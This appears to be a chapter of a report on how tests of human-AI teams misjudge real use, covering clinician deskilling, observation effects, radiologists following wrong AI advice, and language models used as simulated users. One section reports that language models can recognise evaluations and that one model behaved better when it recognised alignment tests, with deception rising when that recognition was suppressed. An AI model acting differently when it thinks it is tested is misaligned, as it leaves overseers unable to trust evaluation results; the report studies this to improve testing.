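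Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

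The less experienced doctors found polyps more often while they had the AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its original rate. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after removal were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval would mean a drop from about 28% to 23%, so the study does not rule out a decline nearly as large as the Polish one.

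The doctors in Norway had also stopped using the AI altogether, while those in Poland still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone, which would fit an explanation based on effort. But the Norwegian study took much longer, about two years for the less experienced doctors, who may have improved enough with practice to hide a small loss.

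*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, reports that the detection rate in examinations without AI did not fall and that doctors who already had high detection rates improved. The study took place at a single centre, and its researchers included developers of the AI system. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on loss of skill inconsistent. Loss of skill is a plausible risk, and one study is worrying, but there is no good estimate yet of how often it happens.

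### When AI changes the comparison group

The Polish results raise a further problem for tests that compare people with and without AI. After adoption, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, so the AI appeared to help. But the rate with AI was lower than the 28.4% from before adoption. Chance could explain either difference. If the pattern is real, though, the AI looked useful only because doctors had become worse without it.

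Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have inflated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already used AI.

The same thing could happen within a single test session if people judge each case alone before they see the AI's output. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study in which people searched less of an image on their first look if they knew that the software would check it afterwards. Their unaided score would then be too low, and the test would overstate how much the AI helps. A hospital can reduce this problem by measuring its nurses' performance before any of them use the warning system, because it may not be able to measure that baseline later.

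## People and AI systems that know they are being tested

Nurses in a simulated test usually know it is a test, and knowing this can make them more or less careful than they are at work. A hospital that sees only the test scores can't tell which happened.

### How a test changes behaviour

Reactivity, which many researchers call the Hawthorne effect, is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being observed or studied. A nurse who normally dismisses alerts at a glance might open the patient's record when a researcher is nearby.

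Demand characteristics are cues that participants use to guess what the experimenter wants. If nurses work out that the researchers built the software, they may follow its advice because they want to help. If the instructions emphasise the AI's mistakes, they may overrule it more often than they would at work.

People can behave differently when their mistakes have no real consequences, even if nobody is watching them, as in an anonymous online experiment. A participant who accepts a wrong answer does not harm a patient or face a complaint.

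Tests also tend to measure maximum performance, which is what people can do when they try hard for a short time. Typical performance is what they do from day to day. *Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007) lists three conditions for maximum performance: people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and they work for a short enough time to stay focused. Most reader studies and simulator exercises meet all three.

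Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli introduced this distinction into the study of work in 1988, using supermarket cashiers. They found only a weak correlation between how fast cashiers processed groceries in a short test and how fast they worked on ordinary shifts. A manager who used the test to find the fastest cashiers would often have picked the wrong people, so the test had poor rank validity even though it measured the right skill.

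Differences in effort are the usual explanation for why people perform differently when they know they are being tested. Klehe and Anderson had 138 students look up computer hardware prices on retailers' websites for an hour and a half, with the quick-search function blocked to make the work tedious. The students tried harder under conditions designed to bring out maximum performance, and their results depended more on knowledge and skill and less on how much effort each of them chose to make.

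Extra effort during a test is a particular problem when the test measures reliance on an AI, because checking the AI's advice takes effort. Two nurses may be equally good at spotting a wrong risk score when they look for one, but differ greatly in how often they look on a busy night. A test in which everybody tries hard won't show that difference.

Some effects of taking part in research have little to do with observation. McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014) proposed the term *research participation effects*, also the title of their paper, to cover all of them. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* gives the examples of signing a consent form and feeling disappointed at being assigned to the control group. Nurses who hoped to try a new AI tool might put in less effort if researchers assign them to work without it, which would make the tool look more useful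 than it is.

### The Hawthorne factory

The Hawthorne effect takes its name from a factory near Chicago, where researchers began varying the lighting in 1924 to see whether better light made workers more productive. In the popular account, output rose after every change, even when the researchers dimmed the lights, because the workers were responding to the attention.

The data do not support this account. Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, analysed the original records and concluded that the famous pattern was "entirely fictional". The researchers always changed the lighting on a Monday, and output rose sharply from the Saturday before. But it rose similarly on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because output was always very low on Saturdays.

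Levitt and List did find hints of a smaller effect. Output was 3% to 4% higher during the experiments than before them, but this difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for month-to-month changes in each room. Workers also seemed to respond more to artificial light, which the experimenters controlled, than to daylight, but a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%.

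### How much observation matters

Later research provides better evidence but doesn't establish a single figure for the size of the effect. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 studies designed to measure it, nearly all in the health sciences. Twelve reported some statistically significant evidence of the effect. The combined odds ratio was 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). The odds of a behaviour are the share of people who do it divided by the share who don't. If half of people do something when nobody is studying them, an odds ratio of 1.17 means that about 54% do it when they are being studied.

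That average combines very different experiences, from answering a questionnaire to having an observer in the room. The randomised trials alone gave an odds ratio of 1.06, which could be due to chance, while the studies of people who were observed or knew they were being studied gave 1.21. Three studies of health professionals with control groups found no effect. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there is probably no single Hawthorne effect, and that any effect depends heavily on the task and setting.

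Being watched seems to have a large effect on hand hygiene. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used an electronic location system for eight months to record when staff on two transplant wards cleaned their hands. Staff did so about three times as often in hallways where they could see an auditor as when no auditor was visible. The increase began only after the auditors arrived, so the auditors are unlikely to have simply chosen busy times to visit.

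*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports a smaller difference between observed and unobserved behaviour in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. Staff cleaned their hands on 65% of the occasions that human observers recorded. An electronic system recorded 71% over the same period, but only 40% when no observer was present. The unobserved figure covers all hours of the day, so differences between shifts may explain part of the gap.

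Handwashing is quick and every nurse knows to do it, so staff can improve as soon as they see an auditor. Interpreting a hard case correctly takes more than a reminder. Checking an AI's advice probably falls in between, because being watched can make a nurse look at the patient's record but can't give them the knowledge to see that the software is wrong.

Observation can also change how doctors treat patients. Leonard and Masatu (2006), in *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, studied clinicians in the Arusha region of Tanzania. They interviewed patients leaving consultations, including patients seen before the research team arrived, about what the clinician had asked and examined. Quality of care rose by 13 percentage points when the team arrived, then fell steadily. By the tenth to fifteenth consultation it was close to its old level, although an observer was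 still in the room.

In *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap*, Leonard and Masatu (2008) found that the average clinician normally completed about half of the recommended questions and examinations, and about ten percentage points more when first observed. Other clinicians at the same facilities, whom nobody observed, did not change their behaviour significantly, which suggests that the observer caused the improvement, not something else that happened that day.

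The observers were doctors, gave no feedback, and had told the clinicians that the research would not affect them. Leonard and Masatu think the clinicians were responding to scrutiny from a fellow professional. Their data on laboratory tests fit this explanation. In three organisations, clinicians ordered more tests when first observed. But in another, where managers had asked for extra tests, some of which the observers thought unnecessary, clinicians ordered fewer. People under observation seem to move towards what they believe a good professional would do, whether that means doing more or doing less.

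Clinicians in the public sector reacted most, while those in some other organisations barely changed, perhaps because they already worked close to their best. A test will therefore overstate usual performance more at some hospitals than at others. If a developer tests a system with closely supervised nurses, the results may be about right for those nurses but too optimistic for a hospital where supervision is weak.

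Some researchers have found no effect in similar work. *Assessing the Quality of Sick Child Care Provided by Community Health Workers* compared the records of 246 children whom health workers treated under observation with those of 298 whom they had treated earlier. The workers managed 66% of the observed children correctly and 68% of the others. But the comparison relied on the workers' own registers and could have missed a difference in the care they gave, because *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews* notes that such records often fail to reveal incorrect care.

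### Knowing and doing

A vignette measures what people say they would do. Researchers can compare this with what they actually do by sending a standardised patient, an actor who presents the same case to every clinician without revealing that it is a test. In *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care* (2015), Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues made this comparison for 340 health care providers in rural Bihar, India, 80% of whom had no formal medical qualification.

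Each provider answered two vignettes, one about a two-year-old with diarrhoea and one about a child with pneumonia. An actor also visited each provider, playing a father whose child was at home with one of the two illnesses. The right treatment for the diarrhoea was oral rehydration salts, a cheap and widely available mixture that prevents dehydration.

| Diarrhoea case | Vignette | Actor |
|---|---|---|
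| Offered rehydration salts, with or without other drugs | 72.4% | 17.4% |
| Gave fully correct treatment | 3.5% | 0% |
| Gave potentially harmful drugs and no salts | 20.9% | 71.9% |
| Asked how often the child passed stools | 46.2% | 29.8% |

Most providers knew about the salts but did not give them to the actor, so more training would probably have done little to close this gap. Mohanan and colleagues suspect that providers have little reason to give the better treatment because patients cannot tell good care from bad.

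The gap almost disappeared for pneumonia. About 12% of providers prescribed something other than antibiotics in the vignette, compared with 15% when they met the actor. Fully correct drug treatment was slightly more common with the actor (13% against 9%). Providers may have made more effort because they considered pneumonia more serious. Because the gap between test and practice varies by condition, a hospital can't measure it for one condition and subtract it from the test results for another.

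Vignette scores were also only partly useful for ranking providers. Providers who knew more about diarrhoea asked the actor more of the right questions, but those who knew more about pneumonia did not.

Vignettes and visits also differ in ways other than whether the provider knows about the test. In a vignette, an interviewer reads out scripted answers, whereas in a visit the provider sees an actor playing a worried father who expects to leave with medicine. The providers had also agreed in advance to receive an unannounced actor within two months. If that made them more careful with unfamiliar patients, the true gap for diarrhoea is even larger than the one in the table.

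### Which way the error runs for AI advice

Being observed and knowing that no one can be harmed should bias a test of AI assistance in opposite directions. A nurse who is being watched will probably check the AI more often, so the test will understate over-reliance. But if the nurse also knows that no patient is at risk, they may accept the AI's answers just to get through the cases, which would lead the test to overstate it.

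The effect on the AI's apparent benefit can be large. In an invented example, an AI is right in 90% of cases, nurses follow 95% of its correct advice, and the nurses alone would be right in 87% of cases. The calculation uses the formula for team accuracy given earlier.

| Situation | Wrong advice followed | Team accuracy | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 60% | 89.5% | 2.5 points |
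| Test with close observation | 20% | 93.5% | 6.5 points |
| Test that nobody takes seriously | 80% | 87.5% | 0.5 points |

The table assumes that the test changes only how nurses treat the AI's advice. If observation also raised their unaided accuracy by four points, the apparent benefit would be 2.5 points again and the test would have relative validity. Being studied can change behaviour in both arms of a comparison. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of posters and leaflets promoting flu vaccination. Vaccination rose in both groups while it was falling in the wider population, and the researchers wondered whether taking part had influenced everyone.

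But in a test of AI advice, the two groups are likely to react differently to being observed. Nurses without the software have to assess every patient themselves, so they have fewer opportunities to skip the work. Nurses with the software can save effort by accepting its answer, but they are less tempted to do so when observed. A closely observed test is therefore likely to make AI assistance look better than it is.

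The conflicting comparisons of radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory do not settle which influence is stronger.

### When the AI's answer goes on record

Consequences do not always make people more careful about AI advice. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

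In the first session the radiologists worked alone. In the other three they saw results that they believed came from different AI programs. The researchers had written these results themselves and made 12 of them wrong, with four cancers marked normal and eight healthy patients marked abnormal. In one of these sessions they told the radiologists that the AI's results would not be saved, and in the other two they said the results would be saved. In one of those two, the results also included a box around anything suspicious.

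The table covers only the 12 cases where the AI was wrong.

| Session | Cancers missed | Healthy patients sent for a scan |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong advice did a lot of harm in every session. Without boxes, the radiologists followed it more often when they believed the result would be kept. The difference was statistically significant for unnecessary scans (*p* = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (*p* = 0.13).

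Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are reluctant to disagree with an AI when the disagreement is recorded. If a radiologist overrules the software and is wrong, the record can be used as evidence in a lawsuit, whereas a radiologist who wrongly agrees can at least point out that the software made the same mistake. This kind of accountability encourages radiologists to agree with the AI rather than check it carefully.

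However, the evidence for this is thin. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had not fully believed the cover story, which left five. Those five each read eight wrongly flagged X-rays, for a total of 40 readings, so the difference of 5.5 percentage points is about two readings. For missed cancers, the difference is about one reading in 20.

The radiologists also knew that this was research and that nobody could sue them over these X-rays. If being told that a result would be saved changed their decisions, a real medical record might have a stronger effect. Most simulated tests resemble the session in which the AI's results were deleted, because nothing goes into a patient's file. They may therefore understate over-reliance in hospitals that keep the AI's output, even if their participants are otherwise less careful than they would be at work.

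The excluded radiologist also illustrates demand characteristics. The researchers had said they were evaluating several AI programs, but this participant correctly suspected they might be studying the radiologists' behaviour. Someone who suspects this may start looking for planted errors, and will then seem much better at catching them than a colleague who believes the software is real.

### Reducing and measuring these effects

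Unobtrusive logging is often the simplest remedy for reactivity. Many clinical systems already record when a nurse opens or dismisses an alert, so researchers can study reliance without observing nurses in person. In the São Paulo study, the electronic counts were close to those of human observers while both were recording, which suggests that the system measured much the same behaviour. But a log can miss context, such as the fact that a nurse who dismissed an alert after two seconds had just been at the bedside.

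A hospital can also use logs to estimate how much observation changes behaviour. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* describes doing this with Wi-Fi-enabled hand sanitiser dispensers in an intensive care unit. Ten short observation periods within five weeks were enough to detect a statistically significant effect. A hospital could similarly send an observer to the ward at random times and compare how often nurses dismiss alerts when the observer is present and when they are not. The difference would show roughly how far to trust tests that rely on direct observation.

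Habituation means continuing until people stop reacting to the observer. The Tanzanian clinicians needed 10 to 15 consultations, and *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020) found that the effect of auditors on hand hygiene was also temporary. Researchers could therefore discard each participant's first cases, although they would have to find out how many for each task. In a typical experiment on AI advice, with one session and about 30 cases, participants may be more careful than usual for a large part of the test. Even after they get used to the observer, their decisions still lack the consequences they would have in real deployment.

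Cameras may disturb people less than human observers do, though the two have rarely been compared on the same task. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, a meta-analysis, found that about 15% of participants changed their behaviour because of a camera. It suggests letting people get used to the camera and not telling them which behaviour the researchers plan to measure. For example, in a test of how much nurses rely on an AI's advice, researchers could tell them that the study concerns how hospitals use patient records, without mentioning that some of the advice is wrong. The nurses would need a full explanation afterwards.

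Researchers can replace some missing consequences with real incentives, such as paying participants for correct decisions. The payments should reflect what people gain and lose at work. If a missed patient matters far more than an unnecessary visit to the bedside, a payment that treats both errors alike will encourage the wrong behaviour. Large rewards for accuracy can also make a test less realistic by pushing people towards maximum rather than typical performance. The radiologists in the keep-or-delete experiment were told that the researchers would compare their results with their colleagues'. This probably made them try harder, but few radiologists are compared in this way every day.

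Covertly inserting test cases into routine work addresses both the effects of being observed and the lack of real consequences, because people believe the cases are real. Examples include the mammograms added to ordinary screening work and the actors in Bihar. Participants can consent in advance to receiving some test cases without knowing which ones. The method suits work with images or records better than bedside work. A false alert about a real patient would take a nurse away from others who need care, and a nurse sent to an invented patient would find nobody there. Researchers also can't insert wrong AI advice about real patients to see who follows it.

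Demand effects are hard to remove, but researchers can estimate them by creating them on purpose, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth proposed in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018). In a test of a warning system, researchers might tell one random group of nurses that they expect people to follow the software, and tell another that they expect people to overrule it. If the two groups behave almost alike, guesses about the purpose of the test cannot have changed the main result much. If they differ by 20 percentage points, a finding that an explanation reduces over-reliance by five points deserves little confidence.

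### When the AI recognises the test

A large language model's output depends on everything in the prompt, including signs that a case is invented, whereas a conventional warning system calculates a patient's risk in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Test vignettes are often unusually complete and well written, and may end with a multiple-choice question, which a real patient would not ask. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested evaluation awareness.

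Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to classify each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 0.83 on area under the ROC curve (0.5 would be guessing), compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Both the models and the people did better on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

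Those models are now old, and newer ones may well be better at recognising tests. Researchers are still developing ways to measure this ability, including *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for frontier language models. Asking a model directly may also mislead. A model can classify transcripts correctly when asked, yet give the same advice in a test as in real use. It could also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

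Some evidence suggests that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, says that the model recognised many of the alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When the researchers suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, misaligned behaviour, such as deception, became more common in some cases. This experiment is more informative than the first observation because the researchers changed the model's internal state while keeping the test the same.

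Alignment tests are very different from a nurse asking an AI for advice. They often tempt a model to do something plainly wrong, so there is an obvious way to behave well. In a medical case, a model that recognises a test might give a more careful answer, add more warnings, or choose the textbook diagnosis over the one that fits a real patient's messier symptoms. Any of these could change how often the AI is right and how persuasive it is when it is wrong.

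The size and direction of the effect on the human-AI team are therefore unknown. Extra warnings might lead people to reject more wrong advice in the test than they would at work, but might also lead them to reject good advice. No published experiment seems to vary whether a model recognises a test and then measure the decisions of the people working with it.

Such an experiment would be feasible. Researchers could write each case twice, once as a polished vignette and once in the hurried language of a real user, keep the medical facts the same, and give the model's two answers to different groups of nurses. They could also record a model's answers in real use and show them to test participants later, so that the model had no test to recognise. But participants could not then ask the follow-up questions they would ask at work, because any new answer would have to come from a model that might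 recognise the test.

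## Language models standing in for people

In a test with simulated users, a language model takes the person's place, so the test measures reliance on the AI only as well as the model imitates people.

### How a simulated user works

The developer writes a prompt that gives the model a role and a goal. In τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, the prompt might describe a customer who wants to return an air purifier. The simulated customer writes an opening message, and the agent being tested replies. The simulator then writes each new message based on the conversation so far, until it signals that the goal is met. The agent can look up and change orders in a database. A task counts as a success if the database ends up in the expected state and the agent gave the customer the required information. In some tests, a model also fills in a satisfaction survey.

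Simulated users are cheap and fast. In the medical study described below, the researchers paid 1,298 people £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and took nearly eight weeks to collect the data. Bad advice can't hurt simulated users, and they can repeat the same cases whenever a developer changes the system.

A system may do well with the simulator but badly with people. An early example is *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which trained AI agents to play a cooperative cooking game. Agents trained with copies of themselves did well with those partners but worse with people, who played differently from those copies. Agents trained with a partner modelled on recorded human play did better with people.

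### Patients and simulated patients

Bean, Payne and colleagues compared simulated users with people in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

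The 1,298 participants all lived in the UK, and each judged up to two scenarios. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and then ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the participant.

| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
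|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, who used their usual methods, but named a relevant condition less often. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which means its rate was at most about 48%. Simulated users with a model named one 60.7% of the time, so a developer who compared them with the control group would have wrongly concluded that the models helped.

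Simulated users' scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find difficult. Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating people's scores to simulated users' scores across the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users scored ten points higher on a scenario, people also scored ten points higher on average, while a slope of 0 would mean no relation.

| Model giving advice | Course of action | Relevant condition |
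|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The coefficients for the course of action are low partly because the simulated users varied so little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten. With scores at those extremes, a coefficient of 0.33 means that people did about 33 points better in the scenarios that simulated users always got right than in those they always got wrong. A difference of that size would be somewhat useful to a developer, but the estimate is very uncertain. For naming conditions, the simulated scores did not detectably predict people's scores.

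The transcripts suggest that information was lost at two points. First, people did not tell the models enough. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, compared with 91% to 99% of cases when they received the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out some of the necessary information, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

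Second, people often failed to use a correct suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked at random from the suggestions.

The models made mistakes too. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Participants also used the models in different ways. Several mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one seems to have held back information to check the model's answer against it later.

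The simulated users probably did better than the participants because they reported the symptoms more completely and accepted correct suggestions more often. Both groups had the same written scenarios, so the simulated users did not know more about the case. A test in which users rarely omit symptoms or fail to accept correct suggestions leaves out much of what makes the task hard for a human-AI team.

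All three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether people would do better with them. Models that ask better questions could get more of the relevant information from people, but people might still struggle to choose among the models' suggestions.

### Measuring how closely a simulator resembles people

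In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people replace τ-bench's simulated customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, collecting three human conversations per task. They also tested 31 language models in the customer role on the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was always the agent serving the customer.

They combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover how customers communicate, give information, ask for clarification and react to errors. The other two cover how often the agent succeeds and how customers rate it afterwards.

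For each feature of the customers' behaviour, the researchers used the Dice coefficient. If *M* is the simulator's value and *H* is the value for people, then:

Dice = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of *M* and *H*) ÷ (*M* + *H*)

For example, when GPT-4o simulated customers, 49.0% of its messages contained a polite expression such as "please", compared with 15.3% of people's messages. This gives a politeness score of 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, where identical values would score 100. Because the formula compares averages, a simulator could score 100 even if all its simulated customers were equally polite and real customers ranged from very polite to rude.

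For the agent's success rate, they used a calibration error. They sorted the tasks by difficulty, took the gap between the success rates with simulators and with people in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more tasks. In this invented example, the two groups are the same size:

| Tasks | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
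| Easy | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Hard | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Average | 60% | 60% | Calibration error: 20 points |

The simulator's average success rate is exactly right, but a developer would overestimate how well the agent handles easy requests and underestimate how well it handles hard ones, each by 20 points.

The best simulator scored 76.0 on the index, while groups of people compared with each other in the same way scored 92.7. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers, so simulators won't necessarily improve as language models do.

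The agent's success rate was 63.6% with people but higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to simulated customers who volunteer information early, stay polite and seldom push back. In the air purifier task, a person typed only a name and postcode when asked for details and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote complete, helpful sentences and finished in three.

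These success rates are an imperfect measure of good service. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those scored as successes. Replacing the human ratings with a model's would not have solved this, because GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings than people did for seeming human and slightly lower ones for completing the task.

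The index also does not directly measure how well a simulator predicts success. A simulator can sound quite unlike a customer and still give a fairly accurate success rate. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 on communication style, but its calibration error was about 10 points, close to the 8 points between groups of people.

### Why the error can go both ways

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also compared people with simulated customers on τ-bench, but found errors in both directions. They used GPT-4o as both agent and simulated customer, and ran each retail task five times to measure its difficulty. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from none to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempted four tasks each.

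On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with these participants. The calibration error for the American participants was 15.1 points.

Chance may account for part of the first result. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time will fail all five attempts about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some tasks that looked impossible were probably just hard. This doesn't explain the overestimate at the 60% level, which is close to the average for all the retail tasks, but with three tasks per level, one unusual task could have a large effect.

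The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks at each level of simulated success, so the average success rate in simulation was 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%, so the simulated customers were too easy on average in this study too. A full benchmark usually has more tasks on which agents do well in simulation than tasks on which they always fail. Overestimates would then outweigh underestimates, which may be why Zhou, Sun and colleagues found mostly inflated success rates.

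The average for Americans also hides a large difference between speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, a dialect many Black Americans speak.

| American participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
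| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

The simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right for the first group and about 11 points too high for the second. The dialect groups' success rates still differed after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 participants, so its figures are less certain. A hospital whose staff or patients speak differently from a simulator could have a similar problem that the average score would not show.

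An agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. On the full set of retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tested two agents, each with a different simulator, could easily mistake the difference between simulators for a difference between agents.

### The recruits were playing roles too

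In all three studies, the people were recruits playing assigned roles, such as someone returning an air purifier or someone with a severe headache. The studies therefore compare one simulation with another, and the gap between simulated users and people in deployment could be larger or smaller than the studies suggest. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios left out the stress and urgency of real symptoms.

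Assigned goals also rule out some behaviour. A participant told to return a purifier can't decide that it isn't worth the trouble. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied people who were free to give up, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, of whom 793 paid.

Chen stopped a sample of these conversations at several points, had a language model write the customer's next message, and compared it with the real one. Another model rated each message from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored 0.09 points higher than the real ones for customers who later bought and 0.40 points higher for those who did not. Among non-buyers, 25% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 14% of simulated ones.

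The simulated customers also responded too favourably to sales pitches. Immediately after a pitch, 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones seemed to be considering a purchase. A company that used the simulator to choose a sales strategy would probably pick one that was too pushy.

When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, the error fell to 0.10 for non-buyers but became −0.19 for buyers. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other, but this may be too harsh. Averaged over all customers, the error almost disappeared. The simulator could not know who would eventually buy, so even a perfect one would tend to make future non-buyers look too interested and future buyers not interested enough.

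The study covers one company and one language, and no human checked the ratings. Even so, it shows that users may leave partway through a conversation, which tests with assigned goals miss. In a medical test, a simulated patient will usually keep answering the AI's questions after a real patient may have closed the app.

### What simulated users are good for

Simulated users can still be useful for comparing many systems. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models handle a user's emotions, ranked models with two simulators. The rankings had correlations of 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking by people. But each simulator gave a higher score to its own model, and people ranked some models at the top that were in the middle of the simulated rankings. A developer should therefore avoid using one company's model to judge that company's system against its rivals.

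In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used six simulators to replay 351 real sessions in which people pursued their own goals, such as building a web app or a game. They ranked nine agents by how satisfied the simulated users seemed, then compared these rankings with one based on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

The simulator from *SimulatorArena* (2025), an earlier project on whether simulated users can replace people, agreed best with the real ranking. Its Kendall correlation was 0.67, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so without ties the simulator ordered 30 pairs correctly and 6 incorrectly. That is good enough to discard the weakest agents but not to choose between two similar ones. The correlation may be somewhat too high because the same language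 model inferred satisfaction from both the real and the simulated users' messages.

A simulator that resembles people more closely is not necessarily better at ranking systems. In *SimEval-IR*, Zerhoudi (2026) found almost no correlation (0.09) between how well simulated search users passed as human and how accurately they ranked search systems. Ranking accuracy correlated more strongly (about 0.43) with how closely the simulated users matched how far down a list of results people click. Similarly, *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that in several settings a simulator with no persona predicted outcomes better than some that had one.

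Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested the behavioural part of the index that Zhou, Sun and colleagues used, and the results are another reason for caution about it. They planted ten faults in simulators, such as telling them to approve broken work or to favour one agent. The behavioural part of the index detected none of the ten. One of its measures rated simulators as more realistic when they stopped too early, because they normally talked for longer than real users. Three other evaluation methods detected five or six of the faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own method detected all ten, but they had designed both the method and the faults.

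Simulated users are also good at finding faults early. If a chatbot tells a patient with a brain haemorrhage to lie down, the advice is wrong whether the patient is real or simulated. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of medical triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, using simulated patients based on real conversations. The tests reduced the failures that reached real users but did not eliminate them, so the chatbots still needed monitoring after deployment.

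Simulated tests may mislead developers about which problems matter most. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. The agent alone was to blame for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people, where the problem usually came from the customer. A developer working from the simulated failures might focus on correcting the agent's actions when real customers mainly needed help explaining what they wanted.

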